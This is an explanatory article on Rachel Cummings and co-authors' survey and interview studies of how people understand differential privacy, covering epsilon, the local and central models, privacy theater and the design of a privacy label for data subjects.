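# Rachel Cummings's studies of how people understand differential privacy

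## Differential privacy and what a person sharing data needs to know

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result of an analysis. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Organisations meet the limit by adding random noise, as Google, Apple, Microsoft, Uber and the US Census Bureau have done. The people whose data goes into these systems mostly hear the term without an explanation. For example, a patient may have to decide whether to share their records with a medical charity that tells them "we use differential privacy".

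Since 2021, Rachel Cummings, who works on data privacy at Columbia University, has studied how people understand the term "differential privacy". The term is hard to interpret because its definition covers very different systems. The exact records may never leave a person's device, or the organization collecting them may keep them on a server, and the system may add a great deal of noise or almost none.

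### The definition

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, give it in its usual form. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of databases D and D′ that differ in at most one entry, and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words:

- D is the database with the patient's true record in it, and D′ is the same database with that one record changed.
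- A is the whole analysis, noise included, so two runs on the same data can give two different answers.
- S is any set of answers that someone might care about, for instance "the published count is above 300", and Pr[A(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the answer falls in it.
- e^ε (e is the constant 2.718...) is the most by which the patient's record can multiply that probability. Epsilon, ε, is the number that sets the strength of the limit.
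- δ, delta, is a small extra allowance on top, which many systems set to zero.

A smaller epsilon means more noise and stronger protection. With δ at zero, the patient's record can change a probability by a factor of at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10, which is hardly a limit. The limit applies to both increases and decreases because D and D′ can swap places. At ε = 0, nobody's record would make any difference, so the results would be useless.

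OpenDP, an open-source project that keeps a registry of real deployments, points out that the "one entry" being protected may be a person, a user account or a single event. If each person in a taxi dataset took at most ten trips, protecting single trips instead of whole people needs only a tenth of the noise at the same epsilon, but an observer might learn roughly how often someone travelled. Below, an entry means everything one person contributes.

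### Randomised response

Survey researchers used a method that satisfies this definition decades before the definition existed. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many students at a school have used illegal drugs. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro (2022) describe a version of the method in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* in which each student flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, the student writes down the true answer. If it lands tails, the student flips again and writes "yes" for heads or "no" for tails.

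The written answer is therefore true with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 and false with probability 1/4. A student who has used drugs is three times as likely to write "yes" as one who has not (3/4 against 1/4), and a third as likely to write "no". So e^ε = 3, which gives ε = ln 3, about 1.1, with δ = 0.

Suppose a teacher thinks there is a 30% chance that a certient student has used drugs, and then sees that student's "yes". With a factor of 3, Bayes' rule raises the chance to 56%, which is a real increase, but the student can still plausibly blame the coin. The researcher loses little. If a share p of the students have used drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so 400 "yes" answers from 1,000 students suggest a true share of 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%.

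Suppose the student rolls a die instead of flipping the first coin, and tells the truth unless it shows a 1, in which case the second coin decides the answer. The written answer is then true 11 times in 12, the ratio rises to 11, and epsilon rises to ln 11, about 2.4. The researcher's estimate improves, but the same teacher, on seeing a "yes", should now be 82% sure. Both procedures are differentially private, and a researcher could announce either in the same words.

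### Who holds the exact data

In randomised response the student adds the noise, and the researcher never receives the true answer. This is the local model, in which noise is added to each person's data before it reaches the curator, the organisation that collects and analyses the data. Google built its RAPPOR system on randomised response to collect browser settings from Chrome users. Apple has used the local model to find popular emojis and to study memory use in Safari.

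In the central model, the curator collects and holds the exact data and adds noise only to what it publishes. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024), in *Models Matter*, give the 2020 US Census as a well-known example. The Census Bureau held every household's real answers and added noise to the tables it released. Since 4 June 2026, a Department of Commerce order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), has prohibited differential privacy and other added noise in the bureau's statistics. The department prefers coarsening, which means publishing in broader categories, as the Population Reference Bureau's online guide *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer* explains.

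The central and local models differ in how well they protect people if the curator's data is exposed. In *Threat Models for Differential Privacy*, a post for NIST, the US standards agency, Joseph Near and David Darais consider what happens if someone hacks the server that holds the data. In the central model, differential privacy gives no protection against this, since it covers only the program's output. Nor does it protect against most other kinds of disclosure, in which someone learns a person's information through a route the person did not intend. An employee can look at the exact records, a court can order the curator to produce them, and the curator can pass them to a partner organisation. In the local model, all of these people would find only noisy data. Disclosure through published charts is the only kind that both models protect against.

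The central model's advantage is that it is far more accurate than the local model. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard method for a simple count, the Laplace mechanism, which adds to the true count one random number from a bell-like distribution centred on zero, with a spread of 1/ε. For the 1,000 students at ε = ln 3, the typical error (one standard deviation) is a little over one student. Randomised response at the same epsilon has a typical error of about 27 students, because each of the 1,000 answers adds its own noise to the total. This is why the local model is a poor fit for a census, with its small towns and detailed tables. The gap in accuracy also tempts designers of local systems to weaken privacy. The privacy consultant who blogs as Ted notes in *Local vs. central differential privacy* that practical local systems often use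 a high epsilon to recover some of the lost accuracy.

A person cannot learn everything about how their data is protected from the model's name alone. Uber used the central model specifically to stop its own analysts from snooping on riders, so an employee there could not simply open the exact records. Other systems fall between the two models, for example by passing lightly noised data through an intermediary that shuffles it before the curator sees it. Cummings and her co-authors work with the typical case of each model, which is the sensible place to start with someone who has never heard of either.

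### Why consent needs both facts

The statement "We use differential privacy" thus leaves out who can still see the exact data and how large epsilon is. The research group's slides for a 2023 conference, *Lessons Learned in Communicating Differential Privacy to Data Subjects* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2023), list only these two challenges, as "Local vs Central" and "Epsilon".

Consent is informed when the person giving it understands what could happen as a result. One patient might fear that a court will order the charity to hand over their records. Under the central model, the court would get the exact records however small epsilon was, because the charity stores them without noise. Under the local model, it would get noisy records, and epsilon would determine how much they revealed. Another patient might not mind the charity's staff reading everything, but worry that a neighbour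 could pick them out of a published table. Either model would protect that patient if epsilon were small. Neither patient can decide by knowing only the model or only epsilon, and neither is helped by believing that differential privacy is "some sort of crypto-magic", a phrase that Smart and colleagues borrow to describe the misunderstanding. When the law requires an answer, as in a census, people can still choose whether to answer truthfully, and Nanayakkara and colleagues design their explanations for that choice too.

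In practice, it is hard to find out which model a company uses or what its epsilon is. When Cummings and colleagues tried to identify companies' models, they generally had to read technical documentation. Many organisations mention epsilon only in such documents, although the values in use vary enormously. Apple did not publish its epsilon at first, and researchers who reverse-engineered its software found that the loss of privacy was "significantly higher than what is commonly considered reasonable in academic literature". One of the inventors of differential privacy has called for a public "Epsilon Registry" where firms would report such choices. Specialists interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) also considered epsilon a key parameter to disclose.

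Using the name "differential privacy" to hide a weak epsilon is a form of privacy theater, the practice of presenting weak or meaningless protection as if it were meaningful. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro studied this risk in an experiment. They told participants that a script would check which of 200 websites they had visited in the past year, change some of the answers at random, and send researchers only the altered list. If the script changes each answer with probability 25%, each answer has the familiar epsilon of ln 3. But epsilons add up over answers about the same person, so the total for the whole list is about 220. If the script changes only 1% of answers, the total is about 920, and on average 198 of the 200 entries are correct. The script still adds the noise on the participant's own computer, as the local model requires, and the researchers could truthfully call the result differentially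 private while knowing almost exactly which of the sites the person had visited.

The same work suggests that better explanations may not lead to better decisions. Fewer than a quarter of participants changed their minds after reading about the protection. Most had already decided, some because they trusted or distrusted the research team, others because they felt they had nothing to hide. An explanation can still be useful to people who go on to do what they had already planned, because it can leave them better informed. But participants did badly on factual questions while feeling that they had understood, so many of their decisions were probably not informed. Because so few people changed their minds, the rate of sharing is also a poor measure of an explanation. Smart, Sood and Vaccaro expected a good explanation to make people *less* willing to share when the protection was weak, and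 that seems the right standard.

### Cummings's studies and how to read them

Columbia Engineering's *Rachel Cummings*, her faculty page, lists her as an associate professor of industrial engineering and operations research, a post she has held since 2023. She came to Columbia in 2021 from the Georgia Institute of Technology, and she co-chairs the Cybersecurity Research Center at the Columbia Data Science Institute. Much of her other work is on designing privacy-preserving algorithms. Her main studies of how people understand differential privacy are these:

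- 2021: *I need a better description*, with Gabriel Kaptchuk and Elissa Redmiles, two surveys with 2,424 respondents in all on what people expect from the descriptions then in circulation.
- 2023: *What Are the Chances?*, with Priyanka Nanayakkara, Mary Anne Smart, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, a survey of 963 people on ways to explain epsilon.
- 2025: *Models Matter*, by the same five, which they first circulated in 2024, with interviews and a survey of 698 people on ways to explain the local and central models.

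All three rely on vignette surveys, which describe an imagined situation and ask people what they would do or expect in it. In one vignette from 2021, a doctor mentions a non-profit that is collecting medical records for research, and the respondent says whether they would share theirs. Researchers can change one sentence of the story for a randomly chosen group and attribute any difference in the answers to that sentence. The method's weakness is that respondents don't actually share any data. Cummings and colleagues defend it by citing a 2015 study by Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Teppei Yamamoto, which found that answers to such surveys can come close to real behaviour. That study looked at Swiss citizens' votes on their neighbours' applications for citizenship, a quite different decision from sharing medical records. The browsing experiment avoided the problem by deceiving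 its participants, who believed they were deciding about their real browsing histories and learned only afterwards that the researchers had collected nothing.

The surveys report many of their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of an answer are the share of people who give it divided by the share who do not. If 50% of one group would share their data, the odds in that group are 1. An odds ratio of 2 then means that the odds in the other group are 2, so two people would share for each one who refuses. That is 67% of the group, whereas "twice as likely" would mean 100%. The difference between the two readings depends on the first group's share. With an odds ratio of 2, 10% in the first group corresponds to 18% in the other, which is nearly double, but 80% corresponds to only 89%.

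Cummings and colleagues also blur the difference between odds and probability when they describe an odds ratio of 1.91 as meaning that people were nearly twice as likely to share. If 50% of the comparison group shared, that ratio would mean 66% of the other group did, or about 1.3 times as many. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1.27 to 2.88, so the true percentage in the other group could be from 56% to 74%. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, so when the interval includes 1, the survey has not shown a difference.

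## Finding out what current descriptions lead people to expect

An organisation writing a new explanation of differential privacy needs to know what people believe after reading the existing ones. In *I need a better description*, Cummings and colleagues developed a repeatable way to measure those beliefs. They ran two surveys. In the survey of concerns (1,216 people), respondents picked the disclosures that mattered to them, and the researchers tested whether a lower risk made them more willing to share. In the survey of descriptions (1,208 people), respondents read a short description of differential privacy and judged which disclosures could still happen. The researchers then compared those judgements with what the central and local models protect against.

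The procedure is cheap. Cummings and colleagues paid each respondent $0.67 for a survey that took a median of 3.25 minutes, or about $800 in total per survey. They also published their data and code. The respondents were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. Their average age was 37, and two thirds had a bachelor's degree. Earlier research suggests that such samples reflect the privacy attitudes of Americans aged 18 to 50 with some college education, a group that excludes many of the patients a medical charity would approach.

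### Two situations and six disclosures

Each respondent imagined one of two situations. In the salary version, the respondent works in banking, and a friend belongs to an initiative to publish general statistics about pay. The friend asks everyone in their group to enter their salary and job title in a web form. In the medical version, a doctor asks for the respondent's records on behalf of a research non-profit.

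The researchers used earlier work on privacy worries to list six possible disclosures. They tested the questionnaire on five people who thought aloud as they answered it, and let survey respondents add their own worries. Fewer than 2% added anything new.

| Disclosure | What would happen | Possible in the local model? | Possible in the central model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | Criminals or a foreign government break in and learn the person's data | No | Yes |
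| Law enforcement | Police obtain the data with a court order | No | Yes |
| Organisation | The organisation or its representative learns the data | No | Yes |
| Data analyst | An analyst working there sees the exact data | No | Yes |
| Graphs | Published charts reveal the data | No | No |
| Sharing | Data passed to other organisations reveals it | No | Yes |

These answers hold for a typical system, but Cummings and colleagues warn in their talk slides that the correct answers depend on details such as the privacy parameters. The "No" answers assume a reasonably small epsilon, which the script that changed only 1% of browsing answers did not have. An organisation that repeats the study should therefore first fill in the table for its own system.

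### Which disclosures matter to people

The survey of concerns never mentioned differential privacy. Respondents ticked the disclosures they would want to know about before deciding whether to share. For each one they ticked, they read one of three statements, chosen at random: the disclosure would not happen, it was about as likely as someone breaking into their bank account through a data breach in the next year, or it was more likely than that. The researchers chose this comparison because people already have a rough idea of how likely such a break-in is. Finally, respondents said whether they would share.

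For each disclosure, the odds ratios below cover only the people who ticked it. They compare those who read a reassuring statement with those who read that the risk was higher than that of a bank breach. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Disclosure | Ticked it | Odds ratio for sharing: risk like a bank breach | Odds ratio for sharing: no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 60.3% | 1.25 (0.85–1.84) | 1.97 (1.35–2.88) |
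| Organisation | 55.3% | 1.63 (1.12–2.38) | 1.61 (1.10–2.35) |
| Hack | 52.1% | 1.91 (1.27–2.88) | 2.97 (1.98–4.49) |
| Data analyst | 43.5% | 0.92 (0.59–1.44) | 1.23 (0.79–1.90) |
| Graphs | 40.8% | 1.42 (0.89–2.27) | 1.48 (0.93–2.37) |
| Law enforcement | 39.8% | 0.87 (0.54–1.39) | 2.07 (1.32–3.27) |

Telling people that there was no risk of hacking had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 2.97 compared with a high risk. If half of the people who read that the risk was high would share their information, 75% of those who read that there was no risk would. For police access and sharing with third parties, a promise of no risk made a clear difference, but a promise of low risk did not. For analysts and graphs, neither statement had a significant effect.

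Researchers invented differential privacy to protect published results such as graphs, so the survey gives little sign that this core protection persuades anyone to share their data.

Cummings and colleagues explain the pattern through contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that people judge a flow of information by whether it suits the setting in which they gave the information. Someone who gives records to medical research expects analysts to study them and publish charts, so the risk of disclosure in those ways may hardly affect the decision. Some respondents' comments fit this explanation. One, who had ticked the analyst and had read that the risk was high, would still share because the research was good and "I'm getting too old to worry about who sees my medical record". Passing records to the police or to another organisation is outside the purpose for which people gave them,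 so they may share only if there is no risk of that happening.

The theory fits some of the numbers better than others. The authors say people responded by degrees to the risk from the organisation itself because it is an appropriate recipient. But the two ratios for the organisation are practically equal, so removing the last of the risk made almost no further difference. Appropriateness also has to explain both why people reacted to the risk from the organisation and why they did not react to the risk from its analysts. The result for graphs is uncertain too, because its ratio of 1.48 is close to the organisation's 1.61, and only about 500 people ticked graphs, too few to rule out a real effect of that size. The theory should therefore remain a hypothesis, which is how the authors present it.

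### The descriptions in circulation

In December 2019 the researchers searched the web and five years of major news coverage for descriptions of differential privacy until they found no new ones. They collected 76, of which 36 came from industry, 30 from the media and 10 from academic work. Most didn't indicate whether the system was central or local.

The team then sorted the descriptions by similarity into six themes, with each researcher reviewing the sorting at least twice until all agreed. Many real descriptions mix several themes, so the researchers wrote a new one for each theme to test them separately, except for the technical description, which they took from a 2008 paper by Cynthia Dwork. However, nobody outside the survey ever saw the exact wording of the new descriptions.

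They divided the 1,208 respondents evenly among the six descriptions and a control group that read nothing about privacy protection. Respondents said whether they would share before marking statements about the six disclosures as true, false or "I don't know", so the list of dangers could not influence their decision. The last column of this table lists the disclosures against which people expected significantly more protection than the control group did.

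| Theme | What the description told people | More protection expected against |
|---|---|---|
| Unsubstantial | It is "the gold standard in data privacy and protection" | Hack, graphs |
| Techniques | It adds statistical noise without much changing the conclusions | Hack, data analyst, graphs, sharing |
| Enables | Analysts can learn from large amounts of data without compromising anyone's privacy | Data analyst, graphs |
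| Trust | Companies like Apple and Uber use this new mathematical technique | Hack, data analyst |
| Risk | It protects identity and data, so joining carries almost no risk | Hack, law enforcement, data analyst, graphs, sharing |
| Technical | Adding or removing one database item does not substantially affect any analysis | Data analyst, graphs, sharing |

### When higher expectations are wrong

The Risk description, which said that "individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset", had the broadest effect. The odds of expecting protection from hacks were 2.58 times as high among people who read it as in the control group. The ratios were 2.46 for analysts, 2.40 for graphs, 2.27 for sharing and 1.86 for law enforcement. If 20% of the control group thought that a hacker could not learn their data, a ratio of 2.58 would mean that 39% of those who read the Risk description thought so.

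If the medical charity uses the local model, all five of these expectations are right, and the Risk description has done some good. If the charity uses the central model, only the expectation about graphs is right. The patient is now more likely to believe, wrongly, that a hacker, the police, an analyst and a partner organisation could not access the records.

With a small epsilon, "almost no risk" fairly summarizes what the published results could reveal. The sentence is misleading because it leaves out the exact record on the charity's server.

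The other descriptions have the same fault to a lesser degree. All 18 increases in expected protection listed in the table are improvements under the local model, but only the five about graphs are correct under the central model.

Across all six disclosures, respondents' expectations were right less than half the time under the local model and about half the time under the central model. Their answers were too inconsistent to show that they had the central model in mind. Hacks, police access, analysts and data sharing all depend on whether the organisation holds the exact data, so anyone who understood the system would give the same answer to all four. The Techniques description, for example, raised expectations about hacks but not about the police. Cummings and colleagues conclude that people have no coherent picture of how the data moves, which seems right.

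No description significantly changed expectations about the organisation itself, but the questions on this were poor because they covered different things in the two situations. Respondents in the salary situation judged whether their friend would be unable to learn their pay, while those in the medical situation judged whether the non-profit would store their records at all. The authors also found no effect when they analysed the two situations separately.

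The individual increases are less certain because every description began with a sentence saying that the organisation would use differential privacy "to reduce the intrusion into personal privacy". The control group did not read that sentence, so some of the effect may come from this general promise and not from the description that followed.

The researchers also compared six descriptions on six disclosures and did not correct for running 36 tests. They argued that a correction is only necessary with many outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of the 36 tests would be significant even if no description had any effect. They found 18, so chance cannot explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some of the weaker results. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. It keeps 11 of the 18 when applied to p-values worked out from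 the published intervals, including all five for the Risk description. The stricter Bonferroni correction keeps only that description's effects on hacks and graphs. The central warning, that a reassuring sentence can raise false hopes about hackers, therefore holds under both corrections.

### Why higher expectations did not lead to more sharing

None of the six descriptions significantly changed how many people said they would share. The odds ratios ranged from 0.94 for Technical to 1.48 for Enables, and every confidence interval included 1. This is puzzling because the same descriptions led people to expect more protection, and in the survey of concerns, people shared more when they expected protection.

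Cummings and her coauthors argue that a description helps only if it addresses something the reader already worries about. In their example, someone who worries about third parties and reads the Trust description may come to expect more protection against hacks and analysts, but has no new reason to share.

The survey of descriptions did not test this explanation, because nobody asked respondents what they worried about. Its results don't fit the explanation especially well. The Enables description had the highest ratio, yet it raised expectations only about analysts and graphs, the two disclosures that had made no clear difference to sharing. Techniques raised expectations about four disclosures, including hacks and third parties, and its ratio was 0.96. The intervals are wide enough that this ordering may be due to chance. A proper test would record each person's worries, assign descriptions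 at random, and see whether sharing rises only when the description addresses those worries.

The small share of readers affected could also explain much of the puzzle. Suppose the Risk description convinces an extra 19% of readers that hackers cannot reach their data, as in the example above. About half of readers care about hacks, so the new belief matters to roughly 10% of all readers. If sharing among those people rises from 50% to 75%, total sharing rises by only 2.5 percentage points. Each group had about 173 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two groups is about ten points. Even if the effects of several worries added up, a survey of this size could easily miss the total.

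### The conflict with earlier experiments

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, had found that differential privacy did increase sharing of sensitive information, though not sharing overall. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, imagined installing a health app. For each of 14 pieces of information, they chose whether the app could use it only on the phone, could also use it on the company's server, or could not use it at all. Seven of the items, such as medication and substance use, were sensitive. Kühtreiber, Pak and Reinhardt (2022), in *Replication*, chart the sharing of these seven with the server as 34% for people who had read only about the benefits of sharing, 45% for those who had also read a description of the central model, and 40% for the local model.

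Cummings and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in method. The descriptions in the health-app experiment were longer and written for the study, the setting was different, and participants had to pass a comprehension check. Those who failed reread the description, and the researchers removed anyone who failed again.

The check is the most serious of these differences because the comparison groups had no description to be tested on. Xiong and colleagues used it to remove 93 people, a quarter of those who had read about differential privacy, and removed nobody from the comparison groups. The remaining readers were therefore more attentive as a group, and attentive people may differ in how readily they share. The statistical tests also treated every answer as independent, although one person's answers tend to be similar, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

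The German experiment found a larger effect but has the same weakness. Kühtreiber and colleagues recruited a sample that matched the German population by age and gender. People allowed the server to use 37% of items in the control group, 49% after reading about the central model and 48% after reading about the local model. But the check removed nearly half of the people who had read a description and hadn't already been excluded for answering too fast. The difference between the central-model and control groups would vanish if the 124 people the check removed from the central-model group would have allowed 23% of items. It is unknown whether they would have, but an analysis that kept everyone would settle it.

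All of these participants only said what they would do. But explanations also made little difference in the browsing experiment by Smart and colleagues, whose participants thought the decision was real. Short descriptions like those now in use probably do little to change how many people share their data.

The health-app experiments are more useful for understanding comprehension. The last one had no comprehension check, so it kept people who had misunderstood. Xiong and colleagues asked participants whether an attacker who got into the company's database could see a user's real answers. Only 19% answered correctly after reading a definition of the central model, compared with 87% when the description added that personal information could leak if someone compromised the database.

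That description gave the answer away, so a better test is whether readers could infer what it didn't mention. Only 41% of the same readers correctly answered whether the company's own employees could see the real answers, although the employees and the attacker would be looking at the same database. People who learn about one disclosure apparently don't infer the others. This supports the remedy Cummings and colleagues propose, a privacy label that describes each disclosure separately.

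## Explaining who can still see the data

For *Models Matter*, Smart and colleagues, including Cummings, designed a privacy label of this kind and tested it against other explanations. Earlier researchers had made similar labels for website privacy policies and found that people located facts faster in the labels than in the full policies. The team didn't assume a label would work best, so they drafted metaphors and diagrams as well as labels. All of these focused on who could learn a patient's data and left out most of how the noise works.

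Smart then interviewed 24 US residents over Zoom, at least half of whom had no college degree. Each person imagined a non-profit collecting medical records and looked at one format for one model, so only four people saw each combination. Participants explained the protection in their own words, then compared two or three versions.

### What the interviews changed

The diagrams did worst, and the team dropped them. Each had a vertical line for a "privacy barrier", a filing cabinet for the data, and icons for people who might want it. Five of the eight people who saw them called them confusing, and the other three also struggled. In the diagram for the central model, the team drew the hackers on the same side of the barrier as the filing cabinet, because differential privacy doesn't stop hackers from getting at the stored data in that model. Two of the four people who saw this diagram still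 said that the barrier kept hackers out. After a second look and questions from the interviewer, one of them decided that the system had a flaw, a "backdoor" for thieves, which is a fair description of what central differential privacy leaves open.

One metaphor compared the local model to collecting only blurred photographs, and another compared the central model to publishing a mosaic photographed from far away. Some participants liked how short the metaphors were and others wanted more detail. One participant invented their own, in which they cracked open a rotten egg without knowing which chicken had laid it, "so I can't blame the chicken". This captures the deniability that a coin flip gives a student in randomised response. The same person imagined a police line-up in which nobody could pick them out, and another talked of becoming a ghost. Drawing on these ideas, the team replaced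 its metaphors with one in which the data is disguised. In the local model the organisation stores only disguised data, while in the central model it stores the undisguised data and disguises what it publishes.

People mostly liked the labels, but they disagreed about the symbols. Some read green as safe and red as dangerous, while others read red as "stop", meaning that the label's protection was working. Locks made people think of encryption, and one participant pointed out that data used in published reports is "not completely locked". The team first removed red from the lock version, then drew a version with arrows that used red only for blocked flows of data. A small survey found no significant difference between locks and arrows. The team kept the arrows, partly because a lock suggests that somebody has the key. Nobody tested the colour separately, so some readers may still take a red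 arrow as a warning.

Most participants also asked how the protection worked, so the team added a short "process" text, adapted from Xiong and colleagues. It explains that the organisation randomly modifies either each person's data before collection or only the reports it publishes. Ten more people then built their own explanations from the texts and labels. Their combinations varied so much that no favourite emerged, and the team decided to test every combination.

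### The final label

The label has five rows, one fewer than the list of disclosures in the 2021 surveys, because it doesn't list data analysts separately from the organisation's other employees.

| Who or what could reveal the patient's records | Label for the local model | Label for the central model |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal or foreign government that hacks the non-profit | Blocked | Not blocked |
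| Police with a court order | Blocked | Not blocked |
| An employee of the non-profit, such as an analyst | Blocked | Not blocked |
| Published graphs and charts | Blocked | Blocked |
| Data shared with other research organisations | Blocked | Not blocked |

One early draft listed only the disclosures that differential privacy blocks. For the central model, it had a single row about graphs, so a patient would have had to guess about other disclosures. The four "not blocked" rows are the most useful part of the central label because they correct false expectations that the older descriptions created.

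### What the survey found

The team recruited 698 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed each person one of eight explanations of one of the two models. Each of the 16 groups had about 44 people. The comparison text was the one that participants had understood best in experiments by Xiong and colleagues.

To continue, respondents only had to remember that the non-profit wanted medical records rather than, for example, music videos. Everyone got the same easy question, so it could not remove inattentive people from some groups and leave them in others, as the check in the health-app experiments had. Respondents then marked five statements, one for each row of the label, as "true", "false" or "I don't know". They could reopen the explanation at any time, so the scores measure how well people could use it rather than how well they remembered it.

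The first two columns of numbers below come from adding up the published shares of correct answers. The last column gives the estimated difference from the Xiong text across both models, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Explanation | Correct out of 5, central | Correct out of 5, local | Difference from Xiong text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong text | 2.8 | 1.9 | – |
| Process | 2.4 | 1.6 | −0.33 (−0.86 to 0.19) |
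| Metaphor | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.09 (−0.45 to 0.62) |
| Metaphor + process | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.47 (−0.06 to 1.00) |
| Label | 4.2 | 2.7 | 1.15 (0.62 to 1.68) |
| Label + metaphor | 3.9 | 3.2 | 1.26 (0.73 to 1.80) |
| Label + process | 3.5 | 3.0 | 0.97 (0.45 to 1.50) |
| Label + metaphor + process | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.95 (0.43 to 1.48) |

All four versions with a label raised the score by about one question in five, but their results are too close to rank. No text without a label reliably did the same.

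Scores were 1.17 lower for the local model than for the central model. Smart and colleagues suggest that people arrive with expectations closer to the central model and find them hard to change. The scoring also matters, because four of the five statements are true under the central model and all five are false under the local model. A respondent who marked everything "true" would get four right for the central model and none for the local model. On the statement about graphs, which is false under both models, the two groups did about equally well (51% correct for central, 55% for local).

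Some of the wrong answers about the local model may have come from people who understood the explanation but did not believe it. The survey asked what respondents *expected* to be true, and one commented, "Anything can be hacked. No one can be trusted".

Adding a label raised scores for both the central and local models, so people must have been using the information in its rows, not just answering pessimistically. A label that only alarmed people would have raised scores for the central model and lowered them for the local model.

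The results on how people felt about the explanations are much weaker. The metaphor and process texts together raised subjective understanding (odds ratio 1.79, interval 1.01–3.18) but did not significantly increase correct answers. An organisation that judged explanations by how well people felt they understood them would have chosen this combination over the label. The label with the process text raised trust in the non-profit (odds ratio 1.97, interval 1.12–3.47), and Cummings and her co-authors conclude that people trust a list of consequences more when they also learn a little about the mechanism. But adding the metaphor to the same label and text lowered the ratio to 0.94, which this conclusion does not explain.

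Both effects could be due to chance. The team compared seven explanations with the Xiong text on five measures of this sort: subjective understanding, trust, thoroughness and two kinds of confidence in the decision. One or two of those 35 comparisons would be significant by chance alone, and two were. People keep asking for a process text, which is a better reason to put one next to the label. In the survey's comment box, 76 respondents wanted to know more about how the protection worked.

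### Does the label teach to the test?

The label contains the answers to all five questions, so people could score well by copying them. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that an explanation meant to tell people which disclosures are blocked should be tested on exactly that. They add that the label did no worse than the other explanations on trust and the other measures.

The reply is convincing about the purpose, because a patient deciding whether to give records to the charity needs these five facts, and having to look them up does no harm. But the reply doesn't show that the table format was responsible for the improvement, because the Xiong text covers only hackers and published statistics. Under the central model, 91% of the people who read that text answered the question about hackers correctly, almost the same as the 92% of those who saw only the label. People who saw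 the label did better on disclosures that the text leaves out, such as court orders (95% against 44%). Nobody tested a plain paragraph listing all five disclosures, which might have done as well.

Some evidence suggests that the format helps too. The Xiong text for the local model states that the data is protected even if someone compromises the database, but only 33% of its readers answered the hacker question correctly, compared with about 60% across the four versions with a label.

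The German replication by Kühtreiber and colleagues is a further reason not to rely on a single explicit sentence. In their second experiment, 937 people each read one of eleven translated descriptions. One of these described the central model and warned that data could leak if someone compromised the database. In the American study, 87% of the people who read this text answered correctly about an attacker. In Germany only 49% did, and 30% answered correctly about the company's employees. The gap may be partly due to translation and partly to the German sample, which was more like the whole population. The label's scores would probably also fall among the general public, since Prolific users know more than average about security and privacy.

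The German participants did not realize how much they had missed. Only 13% rated the description they were given below the midpoint for ease of understanding, and participants' ratings were only weakly related to whether they answered correctly. Several asked to see an example of how noise changes the data.

A stricter test of the label would include a question about something it does not list, such as whether a company that takes over the charity could read the patient's records. People could not copy the answer from the label's rows, so they would have to guess unless they understood that the answer is yes under the central model.

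### Why willingness to share is the wrong measure

None of the explanations significantly changed how many people would share their records. People were somewhat more willing to share under the local model (odds ratio 1.46, interval 1.07–2.00), which is consistent with the stronger protection it offers.

Smart and colleagues warn against judging an explanation by how many people agree to share. They hope, for example, that a patient who is especially worried about the police would refuse to share under the central model. One of their respondents, who was in a similar position, cited the situation of abortion in the United States and feared that "the government could decide it has a right to that data". If such a patient would refuse after reading the label but agree after reading a vague description, the label has worked, and the agreement is based on a misunderstanding. A charity that chose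 its wording by the number of people who agreed would choose the vague description.

A good explanation should make some people more willing to share under the local model and others less willing under the central model. The team's analysis of the survey estimated one effect for each explanation across both models, so these changes could cancel out. The label alone had an odds ratio of 0.52 for sharing, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.04. That is compatible with either no effect or a large drop, and the analysis can't show whether any drop came from people who had good reason to refuse.

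A high refusal rate would not prove that an explanation was good. The central label covers only differential privacy. If the charity also encrypts its server and restricts which staff can open the files, a patient might refuse because of the row about hackers even though the actual risk is small. The authors suggest extending the label to cover several protections together, which would serve patients better.

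For consent, each person's decision should fit their own concerns. To test this, researchers could ask people beforehand which disclosures would stop them from sharing, then count how many refuse when one of those disclosures is possible and agree when all of them are blocked. The 2025 survey did not ask about concerns in advance, but it did ask people why they made their decisions. Many of the reasons had little to do with the explanation: 151 people mentioned the benefits of sharing, and 75 were not worried about privacy.

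### What the label leaves out

Each row treats protection as all or nothing, and the team assumed a small epsilon when filling them in. A local system with a very large epsilon, like the browsing script that changed only 1% of answers, could have the same five "blocked" rows as a strong one. Smart and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a label would also mislead if the software had errors. They point to the privacy labels in Apple's app store. These are sometimes inaccurate, partly because developers find them hard to fill in, so someone has to check the system behind a label.

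Experts would include more information on a label. For *We Need a Standard*, Onyinye Dibia and colleagues at the University of Vermont interviewed 12 experts from 10 organisations in 2024. All had at least five years' experience of differential privacy, and several had helped build government or industry systems. They named nine kinds of information that a label might need, including epsilon, the model, the accuracy of the results, and whether the guarantee covers all of a person's data or only part of it, such as one day of activity.

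The design has two layers, a summary for the public and technical details for specialists. Eight of the ten experts who discussed epsilon thought the public should see it, and all three who discussed the model thought the public should see that too. They agreed far less on how to explain this information to ordinary people. Dibia and colleagues made a prototype using the published settings of a Wikimedia data release, but *We Need a Standard* includes no test of it. An organisation could use the design as a checklist of what to disclose, though there is better evidence that patients can understand the simpler label's wording.

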